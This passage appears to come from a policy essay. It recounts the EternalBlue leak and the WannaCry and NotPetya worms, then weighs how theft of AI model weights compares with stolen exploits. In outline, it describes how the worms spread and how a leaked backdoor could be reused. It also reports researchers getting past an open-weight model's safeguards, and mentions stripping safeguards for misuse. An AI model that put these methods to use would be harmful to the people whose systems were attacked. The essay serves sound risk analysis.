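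Microsoft quickly replied that most of the leaked exploits no longer worked on updated computers, and its *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists nine that existing patches blocked. The oldest of those patches dated from October 2008, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft confirms it's patched most of the NSA's Windows exploits*, so part of the NSA's collection had not worked on updated machines for more than eight years. The March patch covered four of the nine, including EternalBlue. Three other exploits worked only on products that Microsoft no longer supported, and the company released updates for those products in June.

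Microsoft also told reporters on 14 April that only journalists had contacted it about the released material. This statement is consistent with an NSA warning only if Microsoft meant the files published that day, not the vulnerabilities they exploited.

The outcome could have been much worse if the group had published EternalBlue in January instead of advertising it. The exploit would have been a zero-day, and even the most careful administrators would have had no patch to install. Microsoft seems to have needed at least a month to prepare one, and the Shadow Brokers' attempt to sell the tools, with the surrounding publicity, gave the company that time.

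### Why EternalBlue and DoublePulsar suited a worm

Windows computers share files by exchanging messages over a network. The program that handles these messages runs constantly in the background and has extensive control over the machine. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that specially crafted messages to an old version of this program could let an attacker run code on the computer. EternalBlue sent such messages. The attacker didn't need a password, and the victim didn't have to open an attachment or click a link.

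EternalBlue then installed the DoublePulsar backdoor, which waited for commands. The backdoor disappeared when the computer restarted, but by then the attacker could have used it to load something more permanent.

An NSA hacker could use the two tools to enter one chosen computer, and a worm's author only had to automate the process. The worm looks for vulnerable computers, enters them with EternalBlue and uses DoublePulsar to start a copy of itself, which does the same. Unlike a malicious email attachment, this kind of worm spreads without anyone opening a file, so it can move through an office at night. Offices had many suitable targets because their Windows computers commonly used the same file-sharing program.

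DoublePulsar didn't check who was sending it commands, so an attacker could use a copy that someone else had installed. WannaCry later did this when it found a machine that already had the backdoor.

Security researchers could detect the backdoor too, by sending a harmless query and watching for a distinctive reply. A week after the release, their internet scans found it on tens of thousands of computers, and within two weeks the count passed 200,000. Results varied widely between scans, and Microsoft doubted the early ones. But even by the lower counts, strangers were using the NSA's tools on a large scale well before WannaCry.

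### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release of EternalBlue. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts the files on a computer and demands money to restore them. The ransom was $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days.

SecurityWeek reported that WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries at its peak. Later estimates exceed 300,000. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives more cautious figures of at least 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

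A weakness in the worm kept these numbers down. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it stopped if it received an answer. SecurityWeek describes this as a way to avoid analysis, since the isolated systems that researchers use to study malicious software often answer every request. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the address and registered it later that day. From then on, copies that could reach the address did no harm. By that time, infections had been spreading in Europe for most of the working day, but it was still morning in New York.

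The best-documented victim was the National Health Service in England. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and some other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 had no recorded infection but reported disruption, often because they had shut down their systems as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices and 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment.

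Staff returned to pen and paper, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including at least 139 for patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer. Nearly two-thirds of its better-known figure of 19,494 cancellations is an estimate for follow-up appointments, based on the usual ratio of follow-ups to first visits. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because nobody counted the ambulances that hospitals diverted.

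The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017. In September 2018, the US unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who prosecutors said belonged to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team working for the North Korean government. The Justice Department's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme* announced a later indictment, which described Park and two other men as members of North Korean military intelligence. North Korea denies involvement, and none of the three has stood trial.

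The Justice Department based its criminal complaint against Park on similarities between WannaCry and earlier Lazarus software. One early version of the worm, for example, shared an unusual table of data with Contopee, a backdoor that hackers had used to break into financial institutions. The complaint also includes weaker evidence, such as the fact that all versions of WannaCry were built with the same 1998 programming software as other North Korean tools. The FBI agent who wrote the complaint acknowledged that other programmers still used that software.

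The complaint also describes how the attackers followed work on the leaked exploit. Someone using a North Korean internet address visited Microsoft's technical website on many days from 23 March, though investigators couldn't tell which pages. On 23 and 26 April, the same address was used to read a blog where a researcher at the security company RiskSense was describing his efforts to reverse-engineer EternalBlue. According to emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), RiskSense published its own version of the exploit on 9 May so that security testers could check their clients' computers. The North Korean visitor returned to the blog on 10 and 11 May, and again on 12 May, the day of the attack.

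The public dump let honest researchers study the exploit, and they published a version that was easier to build into other software. According to the complaint, their code ended up in WannaCry. If that is right, the attackers used more than the NSA's original files.

WannaCry made little money. By mid-June victims had sent 327 payments, roughly one for every 700 infected computers, worth about $131,000 in total. Security experts had advised against paying because there were no reports of anyone getting their files back. PYMNTS's *North Korean Hackers Paid Using A Bitcoin Wallet* reports that the attackers moved the bitcoin through exchanges and converted it to Monero, which is harder to trace.

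### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a second worm, which researchers named NotPetya, began to destroy data on computers across Ukraine. It looked like existing ransomware called Petya and demanded $300, but researchers found that victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid.

The attackers first spread the worm through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program with about 400,000 customers, after breaking into the servers that sent out its updates. The security company ESET found that they had put a backdoor into the program by 15 May, and Cisco's researchers found signs of one from April.

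Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread in several ways. It used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, another NSA exploit from the April release. It also used a version of Mimikatz, a tool that a French researcher created in 2011, to copy passwords from the memory of infected computers. With an administrator's password, the worm could log in to other machines and run itself there through ordinary Windows management features.

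These passwords worked even on computers that had the March patch. One infected machine that an administrator had recently logged in to could therefore bring down a network that was otherwise up to date. NotPetya had no equivalent of WannaCry's web address, so nobody could stop it remotely.

ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya infections were in Ukraine and 9% in Germany. The attack hit banks, ministries, an airport and the Kyiv metro, and it disabled the system that monitored radiation at Chernobyl. The worm often reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. Victims abroad included the Danish shipping group Maersk, the American drug company Merck, the delivery firm TNT Express, the food company Mondelez and a hospital group near Pittsburgh.

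Nobody has a reliable count of the machines NotPetya infected. Microsoft detected the worm in 65 countries and estimated fewer than 20,000 infections, but must have missed many. Maersk's chairman later said his company alone had reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, though not all of them were necessarily infected.

Britain and the United States attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility and points out that the worm also hit Russian companies. ESET thought the attackers had meant to hurt Ukrainian businesses and underestimated how far the worm would spread. A Ukrainian police officer believed they had wanted it to spread worldwide as a distraction.

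The NotPetya attackers had collected only about $10,000 when someone emptied their bitcoin addresses in early July. Since the malware couldn't restore victims' files, the ransom demand was probably a disguise, and the small sum doesn't mean the operation failed.

### What the attacks cost

NotPetya's cost is better documented than WannaCry's because several of NotPetya's victims were large companies that had to explain their losses to shareholders.

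| Company | What it reported to investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $260 million in lost sales and $285 million in costs in 2017, after some insurance payments | $545 million |
| FedEx, owner of TNT Express | Lost revenue and extra costs in its 2018 financial year | About $400 million |
| Maersk | Effect on its results for 2017 | $250 million to $300 million |
| Mondelez | Lost revenue and extra expenses in 2017 | About $190 million |

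The four amounts in the table add up to about $1.4 billion, but they don't measure exactly the same thing. A lost sale costs a company less than its full price if the company saves the expense of making and delivering the product, and some customers may have bought later. But Merck alone eventually claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for its losses, as much as the four amounts combined.

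American prosecutors put the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. The three were the Pittsburgh hospital group, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express and a large drug company, evidently Merck. The figure is close to the sum of the losses FedEx and Merck had reported to investors, so it probably isn't an independent estimate.

The usual figure for NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House never published its calculation. The total is plausible given how many Ukrainian organisations the worm hit, but the companies in the table account for only about a seventh of it.

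Estimates for WannaCry are even less precise. Within days of the attack, Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risks for insurers, estimated $4 billion, and two months later it estimated $8 billion. Other early estimates were in the hundreds of millions. The Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* quotes an official whose estimate was "hundreds of millions, if not billions".

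There are reasons to doubt Cyence's figures. If WannaCry infected 230,000 computers, Cyence's $4 billion estimate works out to more than $17,000 per computer. Its $850 million estimate for NotPetya is less than the combined losses of Merck and FedEx. Cyence's model seems to have produced a far higher cost for the attack that infected more computers, although NotPetya probably did more damage by destroying whole corporate networks.

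The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that the NHS hadn't calculated how much WannaCry cost it. A year later the British health department estimated the cost at £92 million. About £20 million of this was for the week of the attack, mostly the value of care that the NHS couldn't provide, and £72 million was for restoring and improving computer systems afterwards. Part of that spending would have been sensible even without the attack.

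The Shadow Brokers' public bitcoin address held about $24,000 when they emptied it. Even if their subscription had earned them a million dollars, the White House's $10 billion damage estimate for NotPetya would be 10,000 times as large. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya collected only about $140,000 from the two worms. A stolen tool's price reflects what the buyer expects to gain from it, and the victims' losses can be many times greater.

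### How much of the damage the leak caused

WannaCry's history is an unusually good test because the attackers had used it before they had EternalBlue. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* describes an earlier version that was almost identical to the one used in May, except that it spread with stolen passwords. It appeared in a small number of attacks between February and April. IBTimes UK's *Symantec cyber sleuths* (2017) reports that on 10 February it reached more than 100 computers within two minutes of the first infection. In late March it infected at least five more organisations.

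The attackers could already spread very quickly inside one network, but EternalBlue let the worm move between organisations without first stealing a password from each. Within weeks of the leak, the same group went from a handful of victims to hundreds of thousands of computers, and the main change was how the malware spread. The attackers may have deliberately kept the earlier attacks small, so EternalBlue may not explain the whole increase.

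Publication seems to have mattered more than theft alone. The Chinese group Buckeye had a related exploit by March 2016 and is known to have used it only against selected targets. A spy has good reason not to release a worm, because it would reveal the vulnerability to everyone. After the April 2017 release, the vulnerability was already public, so attackers had less to lose by being conspicuous.

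#### What the patch prevented

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Managing their internet-facing firewalls better would also have protected them, according to the National Audit Office. This strongly suggests that the leak wasn't enough on its own to cause the damage.

A patch also protects people who haven't installed it, because it slows a worm's spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected computer infects two others every hour. The total triples each hour, so one infection becomes about 177,000 after 11 hours (3^11). If half of all computers have the patch, half of the worm's attempts fail, and each infected computer infects only one other per hour. The total after 11 hours is then 2,048 (2^11), about 99% lower. The March patch probably prevented a far larger outbreak in this way, but a leaked AI model would have no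 such patch.

Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, was only a minor reason that so many computers still lacked the patch after two months, although early commentary blamed it. Kaspersky found that about 98% of the computers affected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free. When another security company tried to infect XP machines with the worm, they usually crashed before it could do anything.

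The NHS's digital agency sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but nobody had a formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. All of them had failed, but it had no power to make them improve. Some trusts were running many versions of Windows after mergers, and hospitals often couldn't update scanners themselves because the manufacturers controlled the software. Updating a computer can also break older programs, so a hospital has some reason to test a patch before installing it everywhere.

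Some of these problems could be overcome. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44% of family doctors' practices in England had applied the necessary patches. Urgency evidently made people act faster, which seems to strengthen McNerney's complaint about the quiet warning.

Microsoft also drew criticism because it had prepared a patch for Windows XP in February but gave it only to customers who paid for extended support. It released the patch to everyone the day after WannaCry struck. Brad Smith, the company's president, instead blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. He compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune, 2017). The comparison is apt about the danger of losing a weapon, but Microsoft could protect targets from the leaked tools with a software update, which isn't possible with a stolen missile,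 and many of its customers didn't install the update.

#### What the attackers could have done without the tools

The leak's contribution to NotPetya is less certain, because the attackers didn't need NSA tools to break in or to spread. They got into Ukrainian companies through the accounting software M.E.Doc, and from there the malware could spread with stolen passwords.

They may have tried this combination first. On 18 May, almost six weeks before NotPetya, ransomware called XData spread through M.E.Doc and hit hundreds of Ukrainian accounting departments. It appears to have used stolen passwords rather than the leaked exploits to move between computers, and it did far less damage. This is weak evidence that EternalBlue and EternalRomance made NotPetya worse, since XData may have done less damage because it was a test or the work of less ambitious people. A reasonable guess is that Russia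 would have attacked Ukraine without the leaked exploits, but that they helped the worm reach more machines in each network. Nobody has published a breakdown of infections by method, so the exploits' share of the $10 billion is unknown.

Without the leak, North Korea or Russia might still have written their own exploit by studying the March patch, but turning a known flaw into a reliable exploit takes time and skill. RiskSense took more than three weeks to publish its version, even with the NSA's working exploit to copy. Attackers without that exploit would probably have needed longer, and more computers would have had the patch by the time they finished.

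A similar vulnerability two years later suggests what might have happened without the leak. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote desktop feature that a worm could also have used. No finished exploit for it had leaked. Microsoft immediately offered XP users the patch for free, and the NSA publicly urged people to install it. A working exploit became freely available only in September, and no worm on the scale of WannaCry followed. Other differences could explain this, such as the difficulty of exploiting BlueKeep reliably and administrators' vivid memories of the 2017 attacks. But the case suggests that the Shadow Brokers leak mattered mainly because it gave attackers a finished tool while many computers were still vulnerable.

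### EternalBlue after 2017

Others also used the leaked tools. In May 2017, researchers found EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the NSA's tools, including EternalBlue, but carried no destructive program. By September, criminals were using EternalBlue to spread Retefe, a program that steals banking details. In February 2018, the RiskSense researcher adapted three other leaked exploits to work on every version of Windows since Windows 2000 and added them to a free toolkit for security testers, which criminals can also download.

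Infections could still be expensive long after the patch. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry spread to 10,000 machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, and forced it to close several factories temporarily. Staff had connected a new piece of equipment without scanning it for viruses. At the end of that year, millions of computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

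Not every attack attributed to EternalBlue used it. In May 2019 The New York Times reported that EternalBlue had helped ransomware paralyse the city government of Baltimore. Nicole Perlroth, who co-wrote the article, later acknowledged in a book that the ransomware hadn't used EternalBlue to spread.

In February 2022, nearly five years after the patch, the US government added the vulnerability that EternalBlue exploits to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and ordered federal agencies to fix it. The listing doesn't show how common such attacks still are. The number of possible targets has fallen, because Microsoft stopped installing the old file-sharing program by default on most new versions of Windows in late 2017. Computers built into factory machines and medical scanners are the most likely to remain exposed, because they can stay in service for decades and their owners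 often can't update them.

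## How model weights differ from stolen exploits

EternalBlue stopped working on every computer that received the March 2017 patch. No update can disable a copied AI model, which makes weights worse to lose than exploits. But a thief could find weights harder to use and to sell, because they need expensive hardware and because free models of similar quality appear within months.

### Proof that the goods are real

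A seller of stolen weights can let a buyer test the model before paying, which the Shadow Brokers couldn't safely do with their exploits. The seller runs the model on a machine they control, and the buyer sends it questions over the internet. The buyer can choose questions the seller has never seen, but doesn't receive the weights. This avoids most of Arrow's problem, that buyers can't value information until they have it.

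A buyer could record the model's answers, much as Charlie Miller feared a buyer would record his exploit, and train another model on them. But training a model this way takes far more answers than a seller needs to give. The seller would have to be more careful with a model that is good at hacking, because one answer could contain a working exploit.

A demonstration shows what the model can do, but not that the seller has its weights. Someone with an ordinary account could secretly pass the buyer's questions to the developer's service and send back the answers. The contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 could have done this. A careful buyer would ask for something that account holders can't normally do, such as retraining the model on a text of the buyer's choice.

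The seller also takes a risk by letting strangers query the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. An investigator posing as a buyer could test the seller's model the same way.

On balance, weights are easier to sell than exploits in this respect, but the buyer still has to trust the seller to deliver the file and not resell it. The difference hardly affects the harm from a free release, because anyone who downloads the file can test it.

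### Size and running cost

The size of a model depends on how many weights it has (developers call them parameters) and how much space each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A model can realistically have a trillion weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo, with their commercial rivals. Ergo appears to have 1.1 trillion weights.

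The Shadow Brokers' first release was about 300 megabytes, so the model would be about 3,300 times as large. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the exploits would take 24 seconds to copy and the weights about 22 hours. The longer transfer would give the developer more time to notice a theft, but it wouldn't stop people from sharing the file afterwards, since anyone can already download open-weight models of this size.

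Running the model takes more than a large disk. To answer at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the memory of specialised processors, which often have 80 gigabytes each:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5

The thief therefore needs at least 13 processors just to hold the model, plus some memory for the text the model is processing, whereas EternalBlue needed only an ordinary computer. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the number of processors to seven, usually with some loss of quality. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour each, 13 processors would cost $39 an hour, or about $340,000 for a year of continuous use.

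Size and running cost make weights harder to sell, because they exclude buyers without the hardware. They also reduce the harm amateurs could do after a public release. But a criminal gang could afford to rent 13 processors, and one copy of the model can serve many people.

### Ord's argument about costly inference

Running a trained model is called inference. Developers can get better answers from a model by training it for longer or by letting it do more computation on each question. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a shift from training to inference would make stolen weights less valuable.

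Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 while the computation for each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training, and that saving shrinks by about a factor of four each year as chips and methods improve. Starting from the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, the saving would fall to about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for the computation behind every answer. Ord expects those payments to be much larger than the cost of training if the thief uses the model at anything like the scale on which customers use leading models.

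A thief with little hardware would also get worse answers. Ord gives a rough rule that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model as much as multiplying its training by 10^0.7, or about five. By this rule, if the thief could use only a hundredth of the developer's computation per task, the stolen model would perform as if it had received about one twenty-fifth of its training. Ord warns against relying too much on the rule, because extra inference helps some tasks far more than others.

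The argument assumes that training stops growing, which is doubtful. The second International AI Safety Report put the development cost of leading models in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, several times the figure for GPT-4. Ord also considers a different future, in which developers use the extra inference during training by letting a model work on problems at great length, then training it or its successor on the best results. Stolen weights would then be more valuable, because the thief would also get the benefit of that computation.

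Running costs also matter less to a thief who wants only a few results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt using 100 million tokens costs $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

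None of those models finished the attack. Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, did finish it but costs more to run. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access to the model for selected organisations, lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Even if every token were output, 100 million would cost $12,500. Operation Zero agreed to pay Peter Williams about $240,000 for his first exploit. A thief might have higher costs than a large company, but those tokens could cost ten times as much and still be cheaper than the exploit.

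Ord's argument is therefore strongest for buyers who want to replace a whole country's or company's use of commercial AI, and much weaker for a spy agency that would run the model against a few valuable targets. He also notes that extra inference helps most on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming. Exploits are easy to check because an attacker can try them, so a state with many processors might get more out of a stolen hacking model than a gang with 13 processors.

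### How quickly the value disappears

An exploit can keep its value for years, as EternalBlue did, and then lose most of it when a patch arrives. Weights lose value more gradually as newer models overtake them, whether or not anyone discovers the theft.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, so AISI built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI published the results on 1 December, less than eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

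A buyer would care even more about how soon a comparable model becomes free. Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several earlier open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

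The gap is longer for hacking. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a more recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

On one measure, GLM-5.3 caught up faster. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, concluded that models with Mythos-like abilities had arrived about five months after the company announced its own.

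A thief would therefore have to steal and sell the weights quickly. Miller learned that some exploit sales took more than four months, which is longer than the 93-day gap that Raschka measured. The theft itself might also take longer than that gap. If a thief could get only 10 gigabytes a day past the developer's monitoring, stealing one terabyte would take 100 days.

These dates apply to models already on public sale. As Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score earlier with models they haven't released, and someone who stole one of those would have a longer lead.

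Model weights lose value quickly, which makes them harder to sell than a zero-day that nobody else knows about, although the buyer can estimate how long the advantage will last. The rapid loss of value also limits the additional harm from a release, because attackers will soon have a similar model anyway. But an old model keeps its original capabilities, whereas EternalBlue doesn't work on an updated machine.

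### Project Glasswing and the lack of a recall

Nobody can patch or withdraw a stolen model. This makes stolen weights easier to sell than exploits, since the buyer doesn't have to worry that the developer will disable them. It also makes them more harmful if someone releases them.

Before anyone hostile has a model, defenders can still fix the flaws it would find. Anthropic tried to do this with Project Glasswing, the closest counterpart in AI to the March 2017 patch. On 7 April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system.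 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

#### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The partners made quick progress on their own products. According to an update in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser.

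Open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, was a bigger problem. By the May update, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

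The backlog then grew. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates in October, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger in early November and only 217 fixes.

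The ledger probably leaves out many of the fixes. VulnCheck had identified 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched vulnerabilities when the ledger showed 202. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's figures of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, or about 12%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that the company wanted people to trust its data without seeing the details. The exact number of fixes is uncertain, but by any of these counts most of the flaws in open-source software were still there.

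Some of the findings don't matter. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner weren't vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it tracked. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number might also be low because patches arrived in time.

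#### Whether the head start helped

Fixing flaws in advance protects people only if another model would have found the same flaws. Some evidence suggests it would. The number of findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck thinks other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more frequent rediscovery. From January 2027 the company will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious vulnerabilities, because it no longer expects them to stay private for months.

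GLM-5.3 ended the head start after about five months. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques. Windows users had only one month to install the March 2017 patch before the release of EternalBlue. But Microsoft had already finished that fix, whereas Glasswing's participants still had thousands to write.

Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. WannaCry, by contrast, began four weeks after EternalBlue's release. This suggests that a model is less of a ready-made weapon than an exploit is, though investigators might not recognise an attack by someone running the model in private.

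### Range of use

EternalBlue could only break into Windows computers. A general-purpose model can look for exploits, write ordinary software and help with scientific research. Banerjee suggests that a thief who removed the safeguards could use such a model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Stolen weights therefore have a much wider range of possible buyers.

Buyers of weights are also less likely than buyers of exploits to reduce the value of each other's copies. A company that uses a stolen model to write software doesn't make the model less useful to a spy. The thief could therefore sell several copies, and most buyers would have less reason to insist on exclusivity. The exceptions are buyers who want the model because their rivals don't have it.

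The same range of uses makes a release more harmful, because no single set of fixes covers them all. Project Glasswing deals only with software flaws, and fixing every one of them would not stop someone from using a stolen model for help with a biological weapon.

Banerjee thinks, however, that a rival developer could learn a model's architecture from its weights but little about how the original developer trained it, unless the training data included internal documents. Williams offered updates for his exploits, but a seller of weights probably couldn't, because someone who had only copied them couldn't make the model's next version.

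### Banerjee's argument about selling access

Instead of selling the file, a thief could run the model and charge the public to use it. Banerjee objects that the thief couldn't match OpenAI's prices. In the exceptional case of a leading model that isn't yet on sale, he assumes the developer would release its best model and undercut the thief, though he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow the release.

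A company can run a model cheaply on a large scale without having trained it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. But Fireworks can rent data centres openly and its customers are willing to send it their work, both of which would be difficult for a criminal to achieve.

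Companies like Fireworks also support Banerjee's conclusion better than OpenAI's prices do, because a thief would have to compete with legal services that run models nearly as good as the stolen one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. Few ordinary customers would take the legal risk of using a stolen model to gain three points.

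His argument is harder to apply to restricted models. In April Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, and in May it said no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It could hardly have responded to a theft by selling the model to the public. Until GLM-5.3 arrived, a thief might have been the only source of an unrestricted model with Mythos-level hacking ability.

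But Anthropic would have had reason to turn away most of the people who wanted that. Advertising to them would also have alerted Anthropic, which could have used a passphrase to confirm the theft. Banerjee is probably right about public sales, but his argument doesn't rule out a private service for a few customers, which seems more likely to make money than a public one.

### Open-weight models and distillation as alternatives

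Stolen weights would have to compete with models that are available for free. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. A buyer who only wants to write software therefore has little reason to pay for stolen weights.

Distillation is another way to get a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Companies often legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

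In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described such campaigns in a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (known internationally as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions to save money. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think it greatly reduces the time and money they need.

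One of their examples is Kimi K3, which they say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 puzzlingly includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5 could only have contributed to later versions.

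Distillation is cheap compared with developing a leading model from scratch. Even at Mythos Preview's high price, a billion output tokens would cost $125,000. The company buying the tokens also doesn't have to break into anything, and it can sell the resulting model under its own name. A company that sold a stolen model would risk the original developer recognising it.

But distillation doesn't replace theft completely. It copies only some of the teacher's abilities, and the student's developer still needs chips, skilled staff and a reasonably good model to start from. Developers can also hinder distillation, and the agencies recommend that they subtly change their models' answers to customers they suspect of it. Most importantly, nobody can distill a model they can't query, so demand for stolen weights should be strongest for models that a developer has restricted or hasn't released.

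Governments are the most likely buyers. Banerjee thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but he doubts it would be worth the money when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, so $100 million would be over $1 million for each day of advantage. The price would make more sense for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times faster, which would let a country do 15 months of research in three.

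Preventing distillation could make theft more attractive. If the agencies are right that Chinese developers depend on distillation, better defences would slow the progress of the leading open-weight models and widen the gap between them and closed models. Stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer, and companies that now distill would lose their cheaper option.

The table shows how each difference affects a sale and a public release. The availability of alternatives probably reduces what a buyer would pay more than any other difference, and the harm increases most because stolen weights can't be recalled.

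| Property | Stolen exploits | Model weights | Effect on selling weights | Effect on harm if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A demonstration can give the exploit away | The buyer can question the model without receiving the file | Easier | Little difference |
| Size and hardware | About 300 megabytes in the first release; an ordinary computer is enough | One terabyte and at least 13 processors for a trillion parameters | Harder | Less harmful in the hands of amateurs |
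| Running cost | Almost nothing | Small for a few targets, very large for use by a whole company or country | Harder, except to buyers with a few valuable targets | Somewhat less harmful |
| Loss of value | Sudden, when a patch arrives | Gradual; free models catch up in about three to seven months | Harder, though the loss is easier to predict | Less additional harm over time |
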